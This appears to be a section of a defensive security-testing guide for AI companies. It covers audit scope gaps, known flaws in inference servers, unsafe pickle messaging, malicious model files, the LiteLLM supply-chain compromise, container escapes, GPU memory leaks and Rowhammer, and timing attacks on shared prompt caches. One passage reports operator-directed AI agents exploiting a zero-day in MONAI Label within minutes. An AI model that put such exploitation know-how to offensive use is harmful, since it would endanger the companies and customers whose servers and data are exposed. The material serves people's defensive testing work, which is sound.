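A company that sells to businesses may already have had outside auditors do similar work. In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm assesses a service company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The examination always covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, often three to 12 months, and lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions.

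To test two-party approval, the Type 2 auditor would do much of what the 80-person company's assessors did, probably with a smaller sample and fewer attempts to defeat the mechanism. The auditor may list three missing approvals as exceptions and still decide that the company met the criteria, so an engineer should read the exceptions as well as the overall opinion.

In an ISO/IEC 27001 audit, the auditor checks that the company assesses its risks, selects controls and explains the choice, audits itself and corrects what goes wrong. The standard lists 93 reference controls, and the company records which ones apply in a statement of applicability. The auditor samples evidence that the applicable controls work, but the certificate gives little more than the company's name, the scope and the dates. It normally lasts three years, with smaller audits in between.

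Both kinds of audit depend on a boundary the company proposes. In a SOC 2 report, management writes a description of the system, and the auditor tests the controls within it. The 80-person company might describe its web application, customer database and support tools, all on AWS, because that was all it ran when it first hired the auditor. The inference servers, weight storage and training cluster came later and aren't in the description. The auditor could then test 25 grants of access to the customer database, find that each was properly approved and issue a clean report without looking at the weights.

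Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake, in which someone judges a whole company by only part of it, an abstraction error. The description can also be narrow because SOC 2 allows a company to leave a supplier's controls out of its report and refer readers to the supplier's own. If the company rents its GPUs from a small hosting firm with no such report, nobody has examined the controls on the machines that hold the weights. NIST's guide likewise lets assessors rely on a separate assessment of shared controls, but they must still confirm that the system uses those controls.

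The period a report covers can also be a problem, since a Type 2 report for January to June contains no evidence about a storage service that the company adopted in August. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings include their assumptions and lapse automatically when these no longer hold. The company could apply this to its own assessment of two-party approval by listing the approval tool, cloud account and storage locations covered, and repeating the assessment whenever one of them changes.

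Before using either report to reduce its own testing, the company should compare the system description or certificate scope with its list of places that hold the weights. Any listed place outside the scope needs its own assessment, even if the opinion on the rest is favorable.

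## Testing the software that serves the model

Penetration testers should spend much of their time on the inference servers that the SOC 2 auditor never examined, because whoever controls one can read every prompt it processes. On 8 November 2026, an attacker used a flaw in SGLang to run code on an inference server at NEAR AI, a company that sells private access to AI models. According to the incident report from NEAR AI (2026), the attacker also downloaded the names and email addresses of about 100 users from an internal system, and took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older deployment.

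The server used confidential computing, hardware protection that keeps data private even from the machine's operator. But SGLang ran inside the protected area, so an attacker who controlled it could see the requests there, including those customers had sent in confidential mode. NEAR AI repaired all its inference servers, replaced its credentials and reported the flaw to the SGLang project. Two days after the attack, the company had not given a CVE number or the affected versions, according to The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026), so other companies that ran SGLang had no easy way to tell whether they had the same flaw.

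Testers can examine the software in the order an intruder would. They find the interfaces they can reach, identify the software versions behind them, try to use the interfaces without a password, and study how the components exchange data. Then they inspect the model files and packages. Finding the reachable interfaces matters most, because many of the serious flaws of the past two years let anyone who could open a connection take over the server.

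### Finding exposed interfaces

The testers scan the network from each starting position in the scope. From the internet, they should find only one open service, the gateway. From inside an inference server, they should reach only the few services that the server needs. They should not be able to reach a dashboard, an internal messaging port or a database from anywhere else.

Testers should also log in to a server and list the addresses on which each program listens. A program that listens only on "localhost" can't be reached from other machines. One that listens on every network interface depends entirely on the firewall to block unwanted connections, so a careless change to one rule could expose it.

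The documentation won't always show which of these a company has. LMCache, which stores and shares cached results for servers such as vLLM, listens only on the local machine by default. But The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) points out that the project's own example for Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, makes it listen on every interface. An engineer who copied the example would have exposed the server unintentionally. CVE Reports' *CVE-2026-26220* (2026) describes a version of LightLLM, an inference server, that can't listen on localhost.

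Such exposure is common, though the public counts are rough. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) found more than 230,000 servers on the internet running Ray, the framework that vLLM can use to spread work over several machines, up from the few thousand they had seen in early 2024. Some of these servers are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or already compromised. A June conference talk listed by OWASP (2026) gave the same figure, but it may have been repeating the 2025 count.

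Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reports thousands of exposed connections that use ZeroMQ, the messaging library behind vLLM's internal channel. The researchers recognised them by the way ZeroMQ opens a connection, but plenty of software unrelated to AI also uses ZeroMQ, and only some of the connections clearly belonged to production inference servers. A company can't estimate its own risk from either count, but it can search public scanning services for its own addresses in a few minutes.

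Testing should also cover supporting databases. In January 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found a database of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it. An attacker could have read this data without attacking DeepSeek's model or inference servers, so a test limited to those systems would have missed the leak.

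### Identifying versions

Next, the testers record the exact version of every component, including the libraries that the inference server loads, and check the list against public records of security flaws. The result is good if the list is complete and the company has fixed every known flaw or can explain why it doesn't apply. An incomplete list is a bad result even if every version on it is current.

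Vulnerability records for model-serving software change quickly. In the last week of November 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-137657* (2026) described a way to make the inference server LMDeploy run out of memory. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, covered a more serious flaw in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on one's own machines. A missing bounds check let outsiders write to memory they should not have access to. Another memory flaw appeared in October, and *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) traced it to vLLM's support for one family of models. The same month, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) recorded an SGLang debugging function that requires no login and can run an attacker's code.

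| Software | Affected versions | What an attacker could do | Severity | Repair or precaution | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp, with its optional server for sharing work between machines | Builds 11450 to 12657 | Run code or crash the server | 9.8 | Build 12658 | Faisal |
| LMDeploy | 0.9.0 to 0.18.0 | Exhaust memory | 7.5 | Restrict access to its proxy | OffSeq |
| SGLang, with its debugging port set | 0.5.10 to 0.5.22 | Run code | 9.2 | Leave the port unset | OffSeq |
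| vLLM, through its Nemotron-VL support | 0.10.2 to 0.24.x | Exhaust memory | – | 0.25.0 | Ferris |
| vLLM, with LMCache's connector | Before 0.30.0 | Crash the engine | 6.5 | 0.30.0 | The Hacker News |

A scanner that reads only version numbers would report the SGLang flaw on every server in that range, although most operators probably never set the debugging port. Testers can check the configuration to see whether the port is set. They should still record a server that is safe only because a setting is off, since an engineer may switch it on during an outage.

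An upgrade that fixes one flaw can also introduce another or leave one in place. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reported that SGLang 0.5.10 fixed three earlier weaknesses. That version was also the first with the debugging flaw. A company that moved to LMDeploy 0.16.0 to fix a code-execution flaw still had the memory flaw that became public in November.

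Vulnerability records sometimes list too few affected versions. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-26210* lists a dangerous messaging port in KTransformers, another serving program, in versions up to 0.5.3. In July 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026) described what appears to be the same port in versions up to 0.6.3. A scanner that used only the older record would not have flagged version 0.6.3.

Records can also be late. vLLM 0.30.0 came out on 22 September, so version 0.25.0, which fixed the Nemotron-VL flaw, was more than a month old when Ferris wrote about it. Companies that upgraded regularly had the fix before most people knew about the flaw, but any that waited for a public warning were running vulnerable software in the meantime.

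Attackers have also become much faster at finding flaws that are not yet on record. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) describes a September campaign against universities in East Asia. An operator gave AI agents a list of addresses and told them to gain control of the machines. On one machine, the agents came across MONAI Label, an open-source medical imaging program, and found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in it in about 11 minutes. The flaw, which has a severity score of 9.8, let them write files anywhere on the server without logging in.

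MONAI Label is less familiar than vLLM, and small programs like it are easy to forget in a production environment. When testers find one, the company should first ask whether it needs the program. The testers can then do what those agents did and spend an hour looking for new flaws, using a detached server.

### Checking authentication

The same agents failed to guess the passwords to a database at one university and a GPU server at another, but exploiting the flaw in MONAI Label required no password.

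To check authentication, testers call every function of every interface they found, first without a credential and then with an ordinary customer's key. Every call without a credential should fail, and the customer's key should work only for the functions customers need. Testing only the main function isn't enough, because vLLM's own key check, for example, leaves several other functions open. Testers should also try a revoked key, because some components may have cached it and still accept it.

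Ray is the best-known example of a service with no login. Its *Security* page warns that anyone who can reach its dashboard or job service can run any code on the cluster. In the campaign that Lumelsky and Elbaz investigated, attackers used these services as designed. They submitted jobs that mined cryptocurrency and searched for cloud credentials, and they used Ray's scheduler to spread to every machine in a cluster.

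The intruders also tried to stay hidden by holding their processor use to about 60 per cent. Ray's dashboard showed no GPU activity on machines where a miner was apparently running. To check whether somebody is already stealing computing time, a tester should compare Ray's figures with those from the GPU or the cloud account.

Ray's maintainers don't accept that the missing login is a flaw, and they never issued a direct fix. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2023-48022*, includes their view that the report is "irrelevant" because Ray is "not intended for use outside of a strictly controlled network environment".

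They have a reasonable case. Ray is designed to run whatever code its users submit, so a report that users can run code mostly describes its intended function. Adding a login wouldn't make a shared cluster safe, because Ray doesn't try to isolate jobs from each other. vLLM's developers similarly rely on operators to isolate the network between machines. Encrypting and checking every internal message might also slow an inference server, with little benefit to many users who have a private network.

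But the dispute is about how people should deploy Ray, and a tester has to report how the company actually deployed it. The dispute has also made the problem harder to notice. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* (2024) found that most static scanning tools didn't alert teams to the disputed record, so a clean scan is weak evidence that Ray is secure. The finding should describe the exposure plainly, for example "a program inside any inference server can submit jobs to Ray without a login", whether or not it has a CVE number.

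Ray's developers have since addressed part of the problem. In *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, Saglam (2025) called authentication "a missing layer" in Ray's security and announced a shared token that every request must carry. The post says the feature would ship as "an opt-out", which suggests that it is on unless someone disables it, but Ray's *Token Authentication* lists "disabled" as the default. An administrator who read only the announcement could easily think that an unprotected cluster was safe, so testers should send a request without the token and check whether the cluster accepts it.

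Someone obtained a new CVE number for that default in November 2025, with a score of 9.3. Arawa's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) shows that the CVE programme withdrew the number within a week, saying the default was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model. The programme later added that the new number conflicted with the older record. The decision may be correct under the programme's rules, but a company that decides what to repair by counting CVEs will overlook the setting.

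To fix the problem with Ray, the company puts the cluster on an isolated network, turns on token authentication, and runs mutually untrusted workloads on separate clusters. Ray's maintainers stress that the token adds to network isolation and can't replace it. Red Hat's *Implementing best practices* describes a platform that applies network restrictions to new Ray clusters by default, which seems better than relying on every engineer to read the security page.

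### Examining how components exchange data

When a model runs on several machines, the machines constantly exchange messages. The sending program converts its data into bytes (serialisation), and the receiving program converts the bytes back (deserialisation). Python has a convenient built-in format for this called pickle. A pickled message can contain instructions as well as data, and Python runs those instructions while it reads the message. If a program reads pickled messages from a network connection that anyone can open, anyone can run code on its machine.

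In 2024, Oligo Security found this error in Meta's Llama Stack, a set of tools for running Meta's models. Its researchers then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server, and named the pattern ShadowMQ. Microsoft's research system Sarathi-Serve also had the flaw, which had not been fixed when they published their report.

More cases followed in 2026. The security firm JFrog disclosed one in LMCache on 7 October, when no fixed version existed, and VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* records another in LMDeploy. SGLang's maintainers had made only incomplete fixes in 2025, according to Oligo Security. Orca Security's *SGLang LLM Framework RCE Vulnerabilities* reported two more network flaws of this kind in SGLang, in optional features for generating images and other media and for dividing work between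 servers. SGLang 0.5.10 fixed both. In July 2026, *CVE-2026-14890*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute INCIBE, listed another in an SGLang backup feature.

| Software | Affected versions | Severity | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCache | 0.3.9 to 0.5.5 | 9.8 | None at disclosure; keep the port on the local machine or a trusted network |
| KTransformers | Up to 0.6.3 | 9.3 | A later change to the source code |
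| SGLang, backup feature | – | 9.1 | Disable the feature or block access to its port |
| SGLang, two earlier flaws | Before 0.5.10 | – | 0.5.10 |
| LMDeploy | 0.9.2 up to, but not including, 0.16.0 | 9.3 | 0.16.0 |
| Modular Max Server | Before the June 2025 repair | Critical | A data-only format, msgpack |
| TensorRT-LLM | Before the May 2025 repair | 9.3 | A secret code that authenticates each message |
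| vLLM | The older V0 engine | Critical | The newer V1 engine, now the default |
| Llama Stack | Before the October 2024 repair | 6.3 or 9.3 | A data-only format based on JSON |

The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) lists two severity scores for the same flaw in Llama Stack. A company's scanner could rate the same server a medium or a critical problem, depending on which score it uses.

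The fixes differ in strength. Llama Stack and Max Server switched to formats that carry only data, so a hostile message can at worst contain wrong values or exploit another bug. NVIDIA kept the channel but had the sender add a code to each message, computed with a shared secret key. This stops attackers who lack the key, but an intruder who takes over one machine in the cluster may find the key there and use it against the others. vLLM's fix came with its new engine, so a company that chose to stay with the old one would still have had the flaw after the announcement.

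Testers can find most of these errors by reading the source code, looking for every place where the program reads from the network and checking what it does first with the data. LMCache and LMDeploy both checked whether a message was of the expected type, but only after decoding it, when any hostile code in it would already have run. A developer reviewing the code quickly might well have seen the check and approved the code.

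The setup is sound if the machines in the cluster exchange messages in a data-only format, over a channel that authenticates both sides and that only those machines can reach. Pickle on a port that any program in the environment can connect to is a serious finding. Many companies will fall between these two cases, using pickle on a private network. Testers should then find out how many machines share that network and which of them run customers' code, because an attack could start from any of them.

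#### A leaked name in NVIDIA Triton

Data exchange on a single machine can fail in other ways. Triton, NVIDIA's general-purpose inference server, runs models written in Python through a separate component called the Python backend. The backend's processes exchange data through shared memory, which consists of areas that more than one program can read and write. Each area has a name, and a program that knows the name can request access to it.

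Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes two mistakes in this design. Under certain conditions, an error message to the user included the name of the backend's private memory area. Triton also lets users register their own memory areas to speed up large requests, but it didn't check that the area they named was theirs. An outsider could therefore learn the private name and have Triton read from or write to that area. Wiz found several ways this access could lead to full control of the server.

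The three flaws in this chain score 8.1, 7.5 and 5.9, according to BeyondMachines' *Vulnerability chain in NVIDIA Triton Inference Server enables complete AI server takeover*. A team that fixed only critical flaws, those scoring 9 or more, would have left the server open to all three, which together could let an outsider steal a model or change its answers.

Wiz reported the flaws on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA released fixes 81 days later, on 4 August. Users needed version 25.07 of both Triton and the Python backend. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Triton Vulnerabilities Could Let Attackers Hijack AI Inference Servers* adds that the update fixed 14 other flaws. Some of Triton's other backends use the Python backend internally, so a company may be running it even if it has no Python models.

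Testers of model-serving software should collect the error messages it sends to customers and check them for file paths, names of memory regions, machine addresses and software versions. A good error message describes what was wrong with the request and includes a reference number for the company's logs. Testers should also use one test customer's account to try to register or request another's resources by name. The server should refuse, even when the name is correct, because the customer making the request doesn't own those resources.

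### Why the same errors recur

Copied code explains part of the pattern. The vulnerable file in SGLang began "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server borrowed from both projects. Oligo Security attributes the copying to competition on speed, which naturally leads developers to reuse a rival's fast design, rather than to carelessness. The documentation for the unsafe function also rarely warned about its risks, and AI coding tools may reproduce the same examples. A flaw in one inference server is therefore a reason for a company to search the others it runs, along with its own code, without waiting for each project to publish a warning.

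Copying is probably only part of the explanation. LightLLM had the same weakness over WebSockets, where a pasted ZeroMQ function would not have worked. Pickle is the easiest way to send a complicated Python object, and it works well in a laboratory where one team owns all the machines. Many of these interfaces began in that setting, but the software then moved into companies where one network might connect customers' agents, monitoring tools and a contractor's laptop.

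Fast releases make both problems worse. Every new way of dividing a model between machines needs another internal channel, and the SGLang flaws of 2026 were mostly in optional features of this sort. Testers should list the enabled features and ask who uses each one. Disabling an unused feature also protects the system from any flaws found in it later. The company should repeat the port scan after every upgrade, because the new version may open new ports. A script can do this in minutes.

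### Inspecting model files

A file that stores model weights can also contain code. PyTorch, the software that most developers use to build models, traditionally saved weights with pickle, a format that lets a hostile file run code when it is loaded. Formats such as safetensors are safer because they store numbers and short descriptions and cannot hold executable code.

PyTorch also has a restricted loading mode that is supposed to accept pickled weights and refuse anything else. vLLM began using it in version 0.7.0, after researchers pointed out that a malicious model could take over the server. In April 2025, PyTorch's developers disclosed that a malicious model could still run code in restricted mode in versions up to 2.5.1 (CVE-2025-32434, severity 9.3), and that version 2.6.0 fixed this. So a company could have run a fixed version of vLLM and still been vulnerable because of an older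 version of PyTorch. This is one reason to list libraries as well as main programs.

Some models also come with their own Python files, which the inference server runs if the operator allows it. Engineers often enable this to get an unusual model working and then leave it enabled for later models. The setting may be justified for a model whose code someone has read, but enabling it by default across the cluster lets anyone who can change a model folder run programs on the servers.

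Files other than weights also need checking. One of the three flaws fixed in SGLang 0.5.10 was in a tool that replays saved requests after a crash. An attacker who got an engineer to replay a malicious file could run code on the engineer's machine, which may have wider permissions than the server.

The system passes if every production model is in a data-only format, its fingerprint matches the one the company recorded when it approved the model, and the server refuses to load a file that doesn't match. Testers can check the last requirement by changing one byte in a copy of the file on the detached server. If the altered model loads, the company has no reliable protection against someone swapping its weights. The problem is worse if the account that runs the server can also write to the model folder, because a brief intrusion could then become permanent.

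A matching fingerprint confirms only that the file is the one the publisher released, and a dishonest publisher could have released a hostile file. For models from little-known sources, someone should convert the weights to a safe format on an isolated machine before they reach production.

### Checking packages and gateways

An inference server may depend on hundreds of third-party packages. Many AI companies install one called LiteLLM, a gateway that lets their software call different models through a single interface. It is an attractive target because it often holds the access keys for all of those models.

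On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that these versions contained code that searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to an address the attackers controlled. Version 1.82.8 also included a file that Python processes whenever it starts, so it could do harm even if LiteLLM was installed but never run.

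The attackers apparently got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build pipeline used to look for known flaws (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026, *Security Townhall Updates*). Someone had compromised Trivy, and the pipeline automatically installed the latest version. Every step of the pipeline ran in one shared environment, which permanently stored the passwords for publishing releases. The compromised scanner could read those passwords, and the attackers used them to upload their packages directly to PyPI. They didn't change LiteLLM's source code, so a customer could not have found the attack by reviewing it.

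PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes, but the project advised anyone who had installed LiteLLM between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that day to check their systems. The longer period is safer to use. FutureSearch, which first reported the attack to PyPI, writes in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that hundreds of bots flooded the public discussion and that the owner's account closed it as "not planned". The project's own page was therefore a poor source of information during those hours.

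Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because its build pinned packages to specific versions. Pinning the scanner's version in the same way would have protected LiteLLM from the altered scanner. Dholakia and Jaff also planned to run each stage of the build separately and to replace the permanent passwords with credentials that expire quickly. The project now signs its container images so users can check who made them.

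Testers can check a company's own pipeline for each of these weaknesses. They read the build files for packages without a fixed version, including scanners and other tools that never reach production. They also place a harmless package with a higher version number in the internal repository and start a build, which should ignore the new package. Then they run a small program in the scanning step that lists the names of the credentials it can read. If the list includes the password for publishing releases, the company has the same weakness that LiteLLM had in March.

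LiteLLM's maintainers also want to delay adopting new versions of third-party packages, so that others have time to notice an attack. Even a one-day delay would have avoided both false releases. But the same delay would apply to security fixes, and AI agents can now find and exploit a flaw in minutes. A company could keep the delay for ordinary updates and let an engineer approve an urgent fix early, after comparing the package with the project's source code. That comparison would have caught the false LiteLLM versions, because they contained code that was not in the project's repository.

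## Testing the separation between customers and workloads

Some AI companies let paying customers run code on their servers, because a customer who uploads a model can often upload programs with it. Even customers who only send prompts usually share machines with one another. Testers therefore need to find out whether one tenant (a customer or workload that shares hardware or software with others) can read or change what belongs to another.

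| What tenants may share | What should separate them | What a failure could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Host kernel, the core of the machine's operating system | The kernel's limits on each container, or a virtual machine with its own kernel | Everything on the machine |
| Container runtime, the software that starts containers | Code that treats every customer's files as hostile | Everything on the machine |
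| Accelerator and its memory | A driver that clears memory between programs, or fixed partitions | Prompts, answers and weights |
| Cache of earlier prompts | A label that ties each entry to one customer | What other customers have asked |
| Network | Rules on which services each container can reach, with encryption and logins behind them | Internal services and traffic |
| Storage account | Permissions tied to each customer's identity | Documents, models and training data |

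### How a container escape happens

All the containers on a machine use the same kernel. In a container escape, a program breaks out of its container and reaches the host machine, which may be running other customers' containers.

Containers that use GPUs have an extra weak point because most rely on NVIDIA's Container Toolkit to connect them to the GPU and its driver. Wiz explains that the toolkit does part of this work while the container is still starting, before all the usual restrictions apply. It also uses the host's privileges to handle files from the customer's image, the package from which the container starts. A small mistake at this stage can give a customer control of the host.

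Wiz found such a mistake in 2024 (CVE-2024-0132). The toolkit checked file paths in the image a moment before using them, and a malicious image could change where the paths led in between. The image's owner could then read all of the host's files and take over the machine. At some cloud providers, the flaw exposed a whole cluster that several customers shared. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes work with Replicate and DigitalOcean, two companies that host customers' models, to fix it.

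The first patch for CVE-2024-0132 was incomplete. CSA Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) listed versions up to 1.16.1 as affected, so a scanner that used this list would have passed version 1.16.2. But NVIDIA's security team and Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* found that the patch could be bypassed. Version 1.17.4 fixed both problems.

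A second flaw followed in 2025. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a toolkit program that ran with full privileges on the host but took some of its settings from the customer's image. A customer could use those settings to make the program load the customer's code. The flaw (CVE-2025-23266) has a severity score of 9.0, and version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixes it. Companies that can't upgrade can turn off the affected feature.

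Companies that connected containers to GPUs through the Container Device Interface (CDI) avoided the first flaw, because CDI bypassed the code that caused it, but they could still have had the second. In toolkit versions before 1.17.5, the second flaw affected only systems that used CDI. Testers should therefore record how each host connects its containers to GPUs as well as which toolkit version it runs.

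A server can be at risk even if it doesn't face the internet, because the attack arrives inside an image. Machines that run images from customers or public sources are the most urgent to repair. After the upgrade, testers can try to exploit the known flaws on a detached server. This test would have revealed the incomplete patch.

### Running a customer's model means running a customer's code

In 2024, Wiz researchers signed up as customers of three companies that run other people's models. They ran their own code at all three by using the services more or less as intended, then looked for ways to reach other customers.

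Wiz uploaded a model to Hugging Face in the pickle format with its own code inside. Wiz reports that Hugging Face scanned such files and flagged dangerous ones, but ran them anyway because many of its users depended on the format. That is defensible if the model runs in a well-isolated environment. Here, the container could obtain its host machine's identity from Amazon's cloud, and that identity gave access to the cluster's secrets. Wiz concluded that an attacker could have reached other customers' private models. It recommended a setting that stops containers from obtaining the machine's identity.

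Hugging Face also hosts customers' applications and builds them from instructions the customers supply. The finished applications were well isolated, but the build process could reach an internal store of container images that also served other customers. Wiz could have overwritten those images and changed what other customers ran. A tester who examined only running applications would have missed this problem. The fix is to require a login for the store and limit each build to its own images.

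At Replicate, the customer's model ran beside a trusted program that fetched requests from a queue. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* explains that the model and the program shared a network connection, and that the queue held requests from many customers. The researchers could intercept prompts and alter the answers. This worked only because the model's container had unusually broad network privileges and the internal traffic was unencrypted.

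Replicate already knew about the missing encryption. *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, by @nickstenning, @philandstuff and @zeke, explains that the company thought its network isolation gave it more time to add encryption, but had missed that the two containers shared a network. Replicate removed the privileges within 24 hours of speaking to Wiz and encrypted all traffic from model containers later that month. Testers can look for this kind of mistake by asking engineers which known weaknesses they have put off fixing and which other safeguards they are relying on in the meantime.

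SAP's AI Core service had stricter limits. It stopped customers from running programs as administrator, and a proxy blocked most of the internal network. But, according to Wiz's *SAPwned*, customers could run programs under the proxy's user account, which the network rules exempted. Behind the proxy, the researchers found six file shares that required no password and held code and training data sorted by customer. They also found a deployment service with no login that gave them control of the whole cluster and access to customers' passwords for other clouds.

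SAP deployed its first fix on 16 February 2024. Wiz bypassed it 12 days later using two new flaws, and SAP had fixed everything by 15 May. Wiz believed that requiring logins on the internal services could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident. Testers should therefore start some tests behind the network barrier, even if they can't get past it.

One customer's workloads may also need to be separated from each other. Unit 42's *ModeLeak* describes how a poisoned model from a public repository could steal a team's private models once the team deployed it on Google's Vertex AI. A company that tries out public models should keep them in a different project from the models it trained on private data.

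### Data left in an accelerator's memory

A GPU has a small area of fast memory that programs use for data they need repeatedly. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) found that some GPUs don't clear this memory when one program finishes and the next begins. The second program can then read what the first one left behind, even if the two run in different containers.

"LeftoverLocals: Listening to LLM Responses Through Leaked GPU Local Memory" tested whether one program could read data that another had left in a GPU's local memory. One test program filled the memory with a known value, and a second looked for that value. The tests covered 11 devices and found the leak on hardware from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. Google also saw it on some GPUs from Imagination. The tested NVIDIA and Intel devices returned only zeros, and Arm concluded that the values seen on its devices had not leaked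 from another program.

On one large AMD graphics card, an attacker could collect about 5.5 megabytes of leaked data each time the GPU ran a program, or 181 megabytes over one query to a language model with 7 billion parameters. Sorensen and Khlaaf used this data to reconstruct the model's answers with only a few wrong or missing words. The attacker had to run code on the same GPU at the same time as the victim, and the victim had to use a public model. Sorensen and Khlaaf thought most large cloud providers were unlikely to share GPUs in a way that allowed this attack, but had no conclusive evidence.

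The repair can depend on a setting. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a new mode that stops programs from running in parallel and clears data between them. An administrator has to turn the mode on, and it slows down GPUs that several programs share. An updated driver alone doesn't show that the leak is fixed, so testers should also check that the mode is active. Clearing the memory with a separate job isn't enough either, because an attacker's program might run before that job does.

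AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE* reports that a program could also read data another program had left in the GPU's larger general memory, until version 6.10 of the Linux kernel fixed the driver.

Virtual machines don't always prevent leaks through shared hardware. In May, AMD (2026) disclosed a flaw with a severity score of 8.8 in the part of its accelerators that processes JPEG images. The flaw could let one virtual machine read and change another's data. AMD had released the fix for its MI300X accelerator 17 months earlier, in December 2024, so operators who updated promptly already had it.

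### Flipping bits in another customer's model

Rowhammer is a way to change data without permission to write to it. A program reads some rows of a memory chip so rapidly that charge leaks from a neighbouring row and flips a bit there. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to demonstrate this on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's A6000, which uses GDDR6 memory.

They produced only eight bit flips, but a single flip was enough to reduce the accuracy of each of five image-recognition models by 56 to 80 per cent. One flip can do this much damage because, in the 16-bit format that many models use for weights, changing the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655.

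For the attack to work, the attacker had to run code on the same GPU as the victim, with both sets of data in the same section of memory. Error correction (ECC), which detects and repairs flipped bits, also had to be off. *GPUBreach* (2026) found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. Turning it on can slow these cards by up to 10 per cent and take up 6 per cent of their memory.

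Later attacks need less favourable conditions or do more damage. *GPUBreach* uses bit flips to gain higher privileges on an A6000. *GPUThor* (2026) targets cards with ECC enabled, so ECC is still worth using but is no longer sufficient protection. The *GPUThor* attacker might share the card with a victim, or run an ordinary program on a single-customer machine and try to gain administrator access.

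These attacks all target workstation cards with GDDR6 memory. *GPUBreach* reports that, as of May 2026, nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer on the high-bandwidth memory of server GPUs such as NVIDIA's A100 and H100. A small company that rents cheap shared cards may therefore be more exposed than a frontier developer. Testers can check the memory type, the ECC setting and who shares each card without trying to flip any bits. The safest fix is to stop putting customers who don't trust each other on the same affected card.

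### The 2024 audit of prompt caches

A shared prompt cache can leak information between customers even when every program stays within its own memory. Replies start sooner when a prompt's opening text is already cached, so a customer who sends a guess and gets an unusually quick reply may have learned that someone else sent the same text.

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 commercial providers in September and early October 2024. The researchers measured the time to the first token by asking each model for a one-token answer. Their prompts were 5,000 random letters separated by spaces, so almost certainly no one else had sent a prompt with the same opening.

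For each measurement of a possible cache hit, a "victim" account sent a random prompt, and an "attacker" account then sent a prompt with the same first 95 per cent but a different ending. For comparison, the attacker also sent completely new prompts. Gu and colleagues collected 250 timings of each kind, in random order.

If there is no shared cache, the two sets of times should look alike. The researchers compared them with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two curves:

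D = max over *t* of [F_hit(*t*) − F_miss(*t*)]

Here F_hit(*t*) is the share of possible hits that get a reply within *t* seconds, and F_miss(*t*) is the same share for new prompts. If 70 per cent of the possible hits get a reply within 0.4 seconds, but only 40 per cent of the new prompts do, the gap at 0.4 seconds is 0.3.

If there is no cache, the chance of a gap of at least D between two sets of 250 timings is roughly e^(−250D²). Gu and colleagues required this chance to be below one in 100 million, which requires a gap of about 0.27, or slightly more after their correction for running several tests. A gap of 0.3 would pass. This strict threshold makes the test very unlikely to report a cache that doesn't exist, but the test can miss a cache that saves little time.

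The tests began with one account in both roles. If they detected caching, they moved on to two users in one organisation and then to users in different organisations.

| Widest sharing detected | Services |
|---|---|
| All customers | Llama models at Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, Perplexity and Replicate; a model at OpenAI and Azure that converts text into numbers for search |
| One organisation | Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku; OpenAI's GPT-4o mini |
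| No caching detected | Models at Amazon, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Groq, Hyperbolic, Mistral, OctoAI and Together; Azure's GPT-4o mini |

Eight of the 17 providers cached prompts, and seven of those shared a cache among all customers. Gu and colleagues reported this to the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its search model before the paper came out.

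The audit missed one known case of caching. DeepSeek's service reported using cached text, but its response times showed no difference. DeepSeek said it kept each user's cache separate, and the reported counts supported this.

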